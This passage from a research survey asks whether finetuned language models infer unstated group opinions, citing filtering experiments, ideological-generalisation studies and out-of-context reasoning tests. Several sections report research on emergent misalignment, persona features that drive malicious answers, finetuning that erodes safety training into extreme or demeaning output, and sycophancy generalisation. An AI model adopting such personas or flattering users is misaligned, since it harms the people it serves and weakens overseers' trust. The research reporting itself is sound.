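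The comparison model should go through every step that the main model does. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) studies how one model passes a liking for an animal to another. For comparison, it uses a placebo teacher model finetuned on documents of the same kind that mention no animals.

Shuffling tests whether the model's answers match the survey results by luck. The researcher pairs the answers with the results for the wrong questions, thousands of times, and checks how often a wrong pairing fits as well as the right one. The base model may pass this test too, since prior knowledge is enough to guess, for example, that people prefer chocolate to tripe. A variant keeps the question and swaps in the names of other groups.

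Both sides of a comparison should have the same number of training texts and the same number of scored answers. Otherwise, one side can do better only because its results are less noisy, as the model did against small samples of real reviews in the restaurant experiment.

Finally, researchers have to search the retained texts for anything the filter missed, or the model may have read the answer in training. A sensible search ranks the texts by how similar their meaning is to the questions, then has another language model judge the closest ones, along with a random sample because the ranking can miss things. The judge also makes mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge missed between 17 and 30 percent of the looser matches and wrongly flagged up to 5.5 percent of unrelated pairs.

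### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A hiking forum has 500,000 posts, and researchers want to know whether a model can learn the members' views on meat from their posts about boots, routes and weather. They survey 1,200 members, who answer twelve questions about diet with "yes", "unsure" or "no".

The phrase filter removes the 600 posts that contain "vegetarian diet". The word list removes 14,000 posts, and the subject classifier removes 31,000. The proxy filter removes those 31,000 and another 64,000 about animal welfare, climate, religion and health. The other group is a motoring forum of the same size, with its diet posts removed. The researchers train each model five times and collect 1,000 usable answers per question from each run.

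The table covers two of the questions. The error columns use the measure defined earlier, in percentage points. The other cells give the percentages of "yes", "unsure" and "no" answers. For the general mood, they give the percentages of the forum's posts on other subjects that are positive, mixed and negative.

| Source of answers | Could you happily give up meat? | Error | Is a diet without meat healthy? | Error |
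|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of members | 56 / 17 / 27 | – | 58 / 22 / 20 | – |
| Forum, unfiltered | 55 / 18 / 27 | 1 | 57 / 22 / 21 | 1 |
| Forum, phrase filter | 55 / 17 / 28 | 1 | 57 / 23 / 20 | 1 |
| Forum, word list | 53 / 19 / 28 | 3 | 57 / 22 / 21 | 1 |
| Forum, subject filter | 50 / 20 / 30 | 6 | 56 / 23 / 21 | 2 |
| Subject filter, 64,000 random posts also removed | 50 / 19 / 31 | 6 | 56 / 22 / 22 | 2 |
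| Forum, proxy filter | 37 / 26 / 37 | 19 | 55 / 24 / 21 | 3 |
| Base model, told it is a hiking forum | 32 / 27 / 41 | 24 | 55 / 25 / 20 | 3 |
| Forum's general mood | 35 / 28 / 37 | 21 | 35 / 28 / 37 | 23 |
| Motoring forum, subject filter | 28 / 25 / 47 | 28 | 57 / 24 / 19 | 2 |

Sampling alone produces an error of about 1.7 points here, mostly because only 1,200 members answered, so differences of about a point between rows are within the sampling error.

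To measure the evidence for inference, take the error $E_M$ of the subject-filtered model and subtract it from the smallest error among the rival explanations $c$, which here are the base model, the general mood and the motoring forum:

$$g = \min_c E_c - E_M.$$

For the question about giving up meat, $g$ is $21 - 6 = 15$ points, which supports inference. The result for the negated wording is consistent with this. The model's texts accept "I could not happily give up meat" 31 percent of the time, close to its 30 percent rate of "no" answers. If the "not" had had no effect, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Across all twelve questions, the average error is 5 points, and none of 10,000 shuffled pairings has an error that low.

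The health question has a smaller error, 2 points, but gives no support. The model trained on the motoring forum does equally well and the base model is only a point behind, so $g$ is zero. The filtered model is right about the hikers because they think what most people think. A paper that reported only the filtered model's accuracy would present this as its better result.

Removing 64,000 random posts on top of the diet posts doesn't change the error, but the proxy filter, which instead removes 64,000 posts on neighbouring subjects, raises it to 19. This suggests that the model inferred views on giving up meat from views on animals, climate and other neighbouring subjects. The higher error could also come from losing diet posts that the classifier missed, since any such posts are probably in the same threads and the proxy filter would have removed them too.

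The researchers therefore check the 469,000 posts that the subject filter kept. A judge reads a random 3,000 and flags 157. People read the flagged posts and find that only 8 are really about diet. Real cases are so rare that nearly all the flags are false alarms, even though the judge wrongly flags only 5 percent of the other posts. The judge catches about 80 percent of real cases, so the sample probably contains 10. At that rate, about 1,600 diet posts remain in the training data.

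Even 1,600 missed posts out of 469,000 could matter. When Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish, letting just a few Spanish stories through made the models much better at Spanish. So the researchers run the judge over the whole forum, delete everything it flags (about 24,000 posts, nearly all harmless) and train again. If the error about giving up meat stays near 6, the missed posts don't explain the low error. If it jumps towards 20, the model was mostly relying on posts that stated the members' views on meat, and the claim of inference fails.

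### Removing the subject from pretraining

Even with a perfect result on this test, the answer could have come from pretraining. The base model's poor answer about giving up meat doesn't rule this out, because the model may have learned during pretraining how several kinds of hikers eat and needed the posts about boots only to identify which kind it was imitating. Filtering the finetuning data can show that a group's other writing improves the answer, but not that the model inferred something it had never read.

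To hold a subject out of training entirely, it has to be missing from pretraining as well as finetuning. This is expensive, so most published tests use small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping everything else, including biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, using classifiers to remove either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents.

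Both methods brought the largest models down to roughly chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably fall, except that removing tokens slightly lowered biology scores. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Stray medical sentences in otherwise unrelated documents probably account for much of the difference between the two methods. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English pages.

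These results suggest that models can't easily reconstruct a deleted subject from related ones. The filtered models had plenty of biology to reason from but still couldn't perform like medical students. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with model size, when it should have shrunk if larger models were better at filling in the missing subject. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn from the few texts that slip through the filter.

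O'Brien and colleagues found much the same in models with 6.9 billion weights. They removed about 8 percent of pretraining documents to take out hazardous biology, and the models scored near chance on questions that didn't show them the options. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A test for a held-out attribute therefore needs a prompt that doesn't supply the missing information.

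All of these studies test facts and skills, which should be harder to infer than a group's opinions because errors can't cancel out. The ideal experiment would pretrain a model on data that omits the subject, finetune it on the group's writing with the subject filtered out, and compare its answers with a survey of the group.

Removing all text about a subject also removes what a model needs to interpret questions about it. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Oji and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing the deleted Persian sentences with neutral ones that contained the names without any facts, but accuracy on the hard options fell further, from 32.4 to 28.0 percent. A more workable filter might leave dictionary definitions and recipes in the pretraining data and remove only texts that link diet to hikers or to the forum itself. The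 model could then learn what a vegetarian is without being trained on what these people think of vegetarians.

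## How training on one subject changes answers on another

A model finetuned on a hiking forum's posts about boots can learn what sort of people it is imitating, and it may already have learned in pretraining what such people think of meat.

For a held-out answer $a$ and finetuning texts $D$, this idea amounts to a weighted average over groups of writers $g$:

$$P(a \mid D) = \sum_g P(a \mid g)\,P(g \mid D).$$

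Here $P(a \mid g)$ is the model's estimate from pretraining of how common the answer is in group $g$, and $P(g \mid D)$ is the weight that finetuning puts on group $g$ as the source of the next text. Suppose there are only two groups, with invented vegetarian rates of 5 and 20 percent. If the base model gives each group a weight of 0.5, its estimate is 12.5 percent. If finetuning raises the weight on the second group to 0.9, the estimate becomes $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18.5$ percent, even though none of the finetuning text mentioned food.

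The clues can be very weak. By Bayes' rule, raising the weight on the second group from 0.5 to 0.9 requires texts that, taken together, are nine times as likely to come from that group as from the first. If one sort of person wrote all the posts, 23 posts would be enough, even if each was only 1.1 times as likely to come from the second group as from the first ($1.1^{23} \approx 9$). A subject filter does little to prevent this shift, because nearly every post it keeps is a weak proxy.

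The formula is also limited because it assumes that the texts affect the estimate only by indicating which group the writers belong to. The estimate therefore can't go outside 5 to 20 percent, even if 35 percent of the forum's members are vegetarian. The formula implies that naming the group in the prompt should work about as well as finetuning, which is roughly what He and colleagues found with Reddit forums. The training texts don't have to imply the answer collectively, as they do in out-of-context reasoning, because the model learned the link between the writers and their diet in pretraining.

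This account describes how models behave, and nobody has shown that a network contains a list of groups with weights attached. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain how models respond to prompts, and calls it a hypothesis about what the network represents. Anthropic uses the term "mental model" for its own version, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects among them.

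### Two hundred answers about economics

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports the most detailed test. The researchers finetuned three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same 200 economics questions. The first copy was trained on right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, the second on left-leaning answers, and the third on balanced ones. For example, the right-leaning answer on the best tax base favours taxing consumption at low rates, while the left-leaning one favours taxing capital income and wealth. The researchers used keyword filters and manual review to check that the answers stayed on economics.

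They then asked the models about other subjects. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing), and each model answered every question several times. The *shift* is the finetuned model's average score minus the base model's. A negative shift is therefore a move to the right. *Breadth* is the range of untrained subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. *Amplification* is how much further finetuning moves the answers than a prompt containing a few of the same training examples does. The paper calls the whole effect ideological generalisation.

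Both models' answers shifted in the expected direction in all ten ideological categories, which included criminal justice, medicine, history before 1900 and cultural taste. The mean shift was −0.19 for the right-leaning model and +0.17 for the left-leaning one, nearly a fifth of the scale. Repeat runs in the appendix give about 0.2 in each direction. Answers also shifted in eight everyday categories, including holidays and food. The team asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills as a negative control, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and those answers barely changed.

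Food is the category closest to the vegetarian question, but there is little evidence on it. The appendix lists food shifts only for models trained on musical taste. Scores on food and drink moved by −0.06 in a model trained to like country music, +0.02 in one trained to like pop, indie and hip-hop, −0.02 in one trained to admire classical music, and +0.08 in one trained to reject musical snobbery. Only the last shift is clearly different from zero. The score measures how left- or right-wing an answer about food sounds, which may have little to do with what people on the left or right eat.

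The overall pattern doesn't seem to be an artifact of the judge. When 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option replaced the open questions, the right-leaning model picked the left-coded option 23 percent of the time, the balanced model 60 percent and the left-leaning model 84 percent.

Finetuning data doesn't have to argue about politics to change a model's political answers. The team also built datasets that a company might plausibly use. Training on 62 business and finance questions, on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, produced 73 percent of the full shift for right-leaning answers and 78 percent for left-leaning ones. Training on 50 workplace answers in the voice of a diversity-minded HR consultant produced about 90 percent of the left-leaning model's shift.

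The shifts in the right-leaning and left-leaning models look nearly equal only when we measure from the base model. The balanced model, which went through the same training on the same questions as the other two, also moved right of the base model, by about 0.05 on average across the ten categories. If we measure from the balanced model instead, the right-leaning model moved by about 0.15 and the left-leaning one by about 0.25.

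### Five examples in a prompt

To measure amplification, the team put five training examples in the untuned model's prompt and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different draws of examples. The table compares the resulting shifts with those from finetuning. The last row averages the paper's ten ideological categories.

| Subject of the question | Right, finetuned | Right, five examples | Left, finetuned | Left, five examples |
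|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Health and medicine | −0.13 | 0.00 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Average of ten other subjects | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

Graham and colleagues conclude that a prompt with examples can predict, using little compute, the direction in which finetuning will push a model. Their figures support this for the left-leaning answers. But for the right-leaning ones, the prompt moved answers on criminal justice the wrong way and had almost no effect on average.

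Five examples are also much less evidence than 200 examples seen four times each. Under the group formula, more evidence should move the weights further, so some of the amplification may come from the amount of text rather than from finetuning itself. The team could have tested this by putting all 200 answers in the prompt, where they would fit easily at about 150 words each.

The right-leaning columns are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Five examples produced most of the shift on economics and almost none on other subjects. If a single set of weights on groups controlled every answer, economics and criminal justice would have moved together. Apparently a model can copy a position on one subject without imitating a different sort of person on the others, but finetuning made a change across subjects much more likely.

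### Generic data and a smaller model

Real finetuning data is rarely this concentrated, so the team added 200 generic answers on subjects such as programming and productivity, then retrained both economics models. The left-leaning model's mean shift fell from 0.20 to 0.10 but was still significant in all ten categories. The right-leaning model's shift fell to −0.02 and remained significant only for environment and science.

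In the formula, the generic answers are evidence for a different writer, the ordinary helpful chatbot, so a shift about half the size is unsurprising. Graham and colleagues say the rightward shift nearly disappears because the right-leaning data has to overcome the base model's own leftward lean. A forum whose members mostly post about boots and weather may similarly have a weaker effect than 200 concentrated arguments, although the same people write its neutral posts and its opinionated ones.

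The effect was smaller in Gemma-3, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights. Left-leaning economics data moved its answers to the open questions by +0.09, and right-leaning data moved them by −0.04. The paper describes this as consistent with the main result, but balanced economics data moved the answers by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data did. Because the balanced data is the most relevant comparison, Gemma-3's open answers don't support the right-leaning half of the result. That half is supported more by the forced choices, where the right-leaning model picked the left-coded option 21 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the balanced model and 39 percent for the untuned one.

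### Changes that group inference doesn't explain

Some of the models produced extreme content. The team asked eight open questions about what the model thinks of a social group or issue, none worded to invite hostility. A judge labelled 28 percent of the right-leaning economics model's responses extreme, compared with none from the untuned or balanced models. Some of the extreme responses made demeaning claims about ethnic groups. An inference about the writer of the finetuning data could explain part of this, if the model had learned in pretraining to associate dry arguments for low taxes with a small and unpleasant part of the internet.

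But the right-leaning model also expressed more extreme left-wing views than the untuned model. On 85 prompts designed to draw out such views, it scored 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the untuned model scored 0.11. It scored 0.28 on the matching right-wing prompts. If finetuning had only made the model more conservative, it shouldn't have become easier to prompt into defending revolutionary violence. Finetuning probably also weakened the model's safety training, or made it more likely to argue for whatever the prompt suggested.

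Word associations also seem to affect the answers. The team asked forced-choice questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The untuned model chose "right" 45 percent of the time, models trained on right-leaning economics 47 to 49 percent, and models trained on left-leaning economics 36 to 38 percent. Conservatives presumably don't prefer turning right, so the models can't have learned this pattern from conservative beliefs.

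Tone is another possible cause. In a separate experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and the judge scored its answers on a scale from scientific to credulous. The negative control moved by +0.27, about as much as some of the real categories. The judge was probably reacting partly to the wellness tone, which the model now used for everything. The control did not move in the political tests, so tone is less of a concern there.

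### Sports teams

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested the same idea with much less informative data and got a different result. Each training example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, with a team's name as the answer. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 98 teams from coastal states and another on 99 teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

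He then asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions that he had registered in advance. For eight of them, the base model put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single number. Both finetuned models spread their answers much more widely, and their ratings sometimes moved several points from the base model's, but in similar ways. Both gave higher ratings than the base model for support of gun rights and of abortion. For support of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, they often gave 0, while the base model gave 5. Neither showed a clear lean to the left or right.

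Terry offers two explanations. The models may just have learned to voice opinions, because every training example stated a preference, whereas the base model usually denies having any. Or training may have damaged the models, making the spread of ratings noise. When asked to explain their ratings, the models sometimes replied with gibberish or said they had meant to give a different number, which gives the second explanation some support. A third model, trained to name favourite colours or breakfast cereals, would have helped to separate the effect of the sports content from these two effects.

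Training made both the Southern and coastal models' answers more supportive of gun rights, even though their training data had opposite regional signals. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, the change would have looked like a successful prediction.

### What separates the two cases

Music is no more political than sport, yet training on it changed the models' ideological answers, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. Averaged over the ten ideological categories, Graham and colleagues' country-music model moved by −0.22 and its pop and hip-hop counterpart by +0.15, about as far as the economics models. But the music answers contained attitudes as well as names. When asked what to play for children, the country fan recommended "real songs with real instruments" and lyrics that aren't filthy. A reader could guess something about the fan's politics from that answer, but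 hardly anything from a sports answer such as "Clemson baseball".

Terry's answers also don't sound like they come from one person, since fans usually have one favourite team in a sport and Terry names 98 different favourites. The paper doesn't say whether the coastal dataset leaves out Southern states with a coast, such as Florida and Georgia. If it includes them, the two datasets share many teams, which would help explain why the models ended up so similar.

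The experiments also differ in the model, the training settings and how the questions were asked, so we can't be sure that the content of the answers caused the different results. Gemma-3's weaker response suggests that the model matters too. An easy test would be to train GPT-4.1 on Terry's team names, or Qwen2.5 on the music answers.

Even when the texts point to a recognisable person, the obvious political label may be too crude. Graham and colleagues expected their classical-music snob to lean right. The model moved right by 0.19 on personal relationships, but it moved left by 0.08 on the environment and by 0.10 on non-Western politics. They suggest that a snobbish music professor doesn't fit neatly on the political left or right. On their conference poster, they write that they don't really know the mechanism yet, and that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming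 purely right-wing.

### Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers have looked for these personas inside the network. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) finetuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car repair, then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to see which features had become more active.

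One feature stood out. In ordinary web text, it responds most to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the finetuned models suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that they call "plausible" and that closely resembles the group formula. They suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that finetuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with everything else those characters tend to say.

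*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a direction that causally affects the model's persona in Qwen2.5, the model family that Terry used. Neither study shows that a model can infer the everyday opinions of an ordinary group such as hikers, because a cartoon villain is a much easier character to recognise than a hiker.

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for politics. The researchers finetuned four small open models to lean left or right on one topic at a time, then compared the activity of individual neurons between the left- and right-leaning versions. About 4 percent of neurons differed strongly regardless of which of the six topics was used for training. When the researchers copied the activity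 of these general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

Freezing the general neurons during finetuning reduced the spread to other topics. The paper puts the reduction at about 20 percent, but in the model with the most fully reported results, the average measure of spread fell by a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. Most of the spread remained by either figure, so these neurons are only part of the mechanism.

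According to the formula, pretraining supplies the link between the finetuning texts and the new answers. One can test this by changing what the model learns before finetuning and keeping the finetuning the same. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents that describe the values a model should have. One set of documents attributed a taste for certain cheeses to a concern for affordability, and another attributed it to pro-American values. After identical finetuning on cheese preferences, each model generalised towards the values in its own documents.

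This is good evidence that earlier training can determine how a model generalises, at least when researchers write documents for that purpose. But the effect may not last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

The format of the texts also matters, which is a problem for anyone who wants to finetune on a real group's writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found misaligned persona features in four open models and searched a million web pages for the text that activated them most. Many of the pages were about villains and domination. Finetuning on question-and-answer versions of these pages that kept the human wording produced misaligned answers at most 4.6 percent of the time, and about a third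 of the responses in that case were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers from the same pages, the rate rose to as much as 10.8 percent, and far fewer responses were incoherent.

Graham and colleagues' training answers also came from a language model, so we don't know whether 200 real forum posts would have the same effect on a chatbot. Vetter and colleagues suggest that chatbots may respond poorly to web text because they were finetuned on questions and answers. If so, a model that has only been pretrained, like the GPT-2 in the restaurant experiment, might do better.

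### Right about direction, wrong about size

With two groups, the formula makes the change in the estimate equal to

$$(w' - w)(p_2 - p_1),$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are the weights on the second group before and after finetuning, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates in the two groups. In the vegetarian example this is $0.4 \times 15 = 6$ percentage points. To get the direction right, the model only has to know which group has more vegetarians and which group the texts resemble. To get the size right, it needs accurate values for all four numbers. If pretraining had left it with an exaggerated rate of 40 percent for the second group, the estimate would rise by 14 points instead of 6, still in the right direction.

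Graham and colleagues compared their models' answers with real survey answers, and the results suggest that errors of size are common. They gave the models 1,506 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and scored how closely the answers matched those of each party's supporters, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model | Match with Democrats | Match with Republicans |
|---|---|---|
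| Untuned GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.662 |
| Balanced economics | 0.724 | 0.690 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 |
| Pop and hip-hop fan | 0.696 | 0.620 |
| Country-music fan | 0.619 | 0.677 |

Training on left-leaning economics answers made the model match Republicans less well, but it didn't make it match Democrats any better. The country-music model shifted far towards Republicans relative to Democrats, but the model trained on balanced economics answers matches actual Republicans better. Only training on right-leaning economics answers clearly improved the match with the intended party, and most of that improvement also appears in the balanced model.

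The models may have exaggerated the real groups' views. They may also have become too uniform, giving one answer with near certainty even when a party's supporters disagree with each other. The published scores don't distinguish these errors, but either would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what share of a group holds some view.

The size of the shift also depends on how the training is done. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often the same trait appeared on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line,

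$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50 percent becomes 0, and 90 percent becomes 1.28). Roughly the same line held across models and most training settings, but the slope $\beta$ differed from one pair of subjects to another.

The slope also depended on which layers of the network the team trained. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. With an invented $\alpha$ of −0.5 in both cases, a model that gives unsafe answers to 90 percent of medical questions would give them to 62 percent of do-it-yourself questions in the first case and 49 percent in the second. The group formula cannot account for this difference, because the texts and the behaviour on the trained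 subject are the same in both cases.

If opinions follow similar lines, a researcher could test the model on questions with known answers to estimate the size of a shift and correct for it. The correction might not work for the held-out question, though, because each pair of subjects has its own line.

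## Learning an unstated fact from scattered or hidden traces

Sometimes the missing fact can be worked out from the training texts together, but not from any one of them. For example, members of a forum might never name their town but often mention how long the drive was to some trailhead. With enough posts and a map, a reader could work out the town. A language model that does this during finetuning, and can then name the town with none of the posts in its prompt, is doing out-of-context reasoning.

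The term "out-of-context reasoning" comes from Berglund and colleagues. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts their 2023 experiment, in which they finetuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. The model needed only one stated fact to do this. *Connecting the Dots* studies a harder kind, *inductive* out-of-context reasoning, in which the model has to combine information from many texts.

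Let $z$ be the hidden fact. The training documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$ come from a process $\varphi_T(z)$ that depends on $z$, and the test questions come from a different process, $\varphi_E(z)$. No document states $z$, and no document appears in the prompt at test time. To do well on the questions, the model has to work out $z$ from the documents during training. Pretraining still has to supply background knowledge, such as the map, but the finetuning documents determine the answer, whereas posts about boots don't determine what hikers think of meat.

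### Five cities under code names

In the best-known test, from 2024, researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". Each training example was a question about the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and another place, with its answer. One example gives the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 km.

The researchers compared each code with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't copy a neighbour's location. For each pair, they wrote two kinds of question in five wordings, which gave 5,000 examples per code. Comparisons between codes raised this to 5,045, or 25,225 for all five codes. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, converted about half of the distances to miles and rounded them all to the nearest hundred. This kept the model from matching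 the figures to distances it had memorised in pretraining.

The researchers finetuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with its own codes and wordings. They first tested the models on known cities that were not in the training data but, like those that were, lay more than 2,000 km from the coded city. The models' distances were off by 283 km on average. The researchers then asked questions unlike anything in the training data, which the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The food question takes two steps, because the model has to connect the code to France before it can choose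 boeuf bourguignon over beef Wellington.

A model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unknown city, simply because Paris is famous. To check for this, the researchers used a shuffled-name baseline, which measures how often the model gives the same answer when the question contains a random code. With $K$ codes, let $P(c_j \mid q_i)$ be the probability that the model answers with city $j$ when asked about code $i$. Averaged over every pairing, the baseline is

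$$b = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(c_j \mid q_i) \le \frac{1}{K},$$

because the probabilities of the answers to any one question can't add up to more than 1. With five cities, $b$ is at most 20 percent. A model that always says "Paris" is right for one code in five, which is no better than its baseline. The finetuned models' 56 percent is far above it. The researchers used this baseline for open questions and compared multiple-choice answers with those of the untuned model.

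They also put up to 200 training examples at a time in untuned GPT-3.5's prompt, but it did no better than its baselines. Working out the city from remembered distances when asked therefore seems to have been too hard for GPT-3.5, so the finetuned models probably worked it out during training. The result is weaker evidence about prompts in general, because the finetuned models had 25 times as many examples per code, and a current model that can reason in writing could probably fit a location to 200 distances.

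The models were wrong 44 percent of the time, even though the training data contained more than enough information. With 500 known cities per code, the random errors mostly average out, and by a rough calculation an ordinary least-squares fit would place each city within about 10 km.

One reason is that pretraining can outweigh the new evidence. When the true city was Ankara, finetuned GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even though its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore chose five famous cities. They report that the model could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French city. A forum with unusual views may present the same difficulty, because the model could mistake its members for the most similar well-known type of person.

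### Coins and functions

Of the other four tasks, the coin task is the most like a poll, because a coin's bias is a proportion. Each training example showed a single flip of one of four named coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails equally strongly. The bias was 70 percent in half of the models and 80 percent in the other half. Telling a 70 percent bias from an 80 percent one with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine many examples.

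GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline at identifying which side a coin favored, but it couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did well at both. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, whatever its training data. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of the preference to correctly identify the training bias of 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The weights therefore held fairly precise information about the bias that the models' preferred answers didn't reveal.

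In the functions task, the model was finetuned on pairs of inputs and outputs for 19 simple functions with random names. It could usually write out functions such as $x + 14$, and even $x + 883$, which probably rarely appeared in pretraining, but it struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It could barely combine two functions it had learned, beating the baseline by 6 percentage points.

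Another version of the task had no names, so the model had no label like "City 50337" to attach its conclusion to. It had to infer which two of five functions had produced its training data. It did better than the baseline but was usually wrong. This version is closer to training a model on forum posts, which have no label for the trait a researcher will later ask about.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. These models are now several generations old. The improvement suggests that current models would do better, though OpenAI may also have finetuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differently.

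### Two facts in separate texts

Much simpler inferences can fail completely. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) invented people with names such as BlissfulHarbor and gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010. They finetuned Llama-2-13B on facts about these people until it could recall more than 90 percent of the facts, then asked it questions that required combining two facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

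| Question | Guessing | Facts in separate training texts | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were two people born in the same year, given each one's year? | 50 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100 |
| When was someone born, given a person born in the same year and that person's year? | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Were two people born in the same year, given how each compares with a third? | 50 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

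The model could do the reasoning when the facts were in its prompt, but not when it had to retrieve them from its weights. Training on worked examples of the inference didn't help much. Teaching the model to write out the relevant facts before answering helped when those facts were birth years, but its answers stayed at chance when it had to recall who was born in the same year as whom.

GPT-3.5 could identify Paris, whereas Llama-2 couldn't work out a birth year. The models differ, but the training tasks probably matter too. Thousands of examples were about City 50337, and a model that located the city could predict all of them more easily, so training favoured weights that encoded its location. Llama-2 could learn every fact perfectly without connecting any two of them. By the same reasoning, a finetuned model is more likely to pick up an attitude that affects thousands of posts than a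 conclusion that follows from two particular ones.

Inferring the explanation for observed behaviour is also unreliable. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, without any sample conversations. Pangolin again answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put replies in one chatbot's style into the prompt and asked the model to name that chatbot.

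GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time after one or more German replies, but it also did so 49 percent of the time when given no replies. It didn't identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

The descriptions did have a less obvious effect. When Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words that begin with vowels, the copy that had learned about Axolotl reached 50 percent after four stages, while a copy that hadn't needed seven. Related knowledge already in the weights apparently made the new behaviour easier to learn.

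### Facts that other facts don't constrain

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested facts that are nearly impossible to infer. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for biology, assigns a number to each of its terms, such as GO:0005739 for mitochondrion. The researchers finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 400 pairs of terms and numbers and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. Over 20 passes through the training data, the model gave the right number at least once for only 22 of the 379 (5.8 percent).

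Most of these few successes seem to have come from pretraining. Before finetuning, the researchers had sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having *latent knowledge* of the term if at least one was right. It had latent knowledge of about 40 of the withheld terms, which accounted for most of the successes. For the other 338 or so, the success rate was close to zero.

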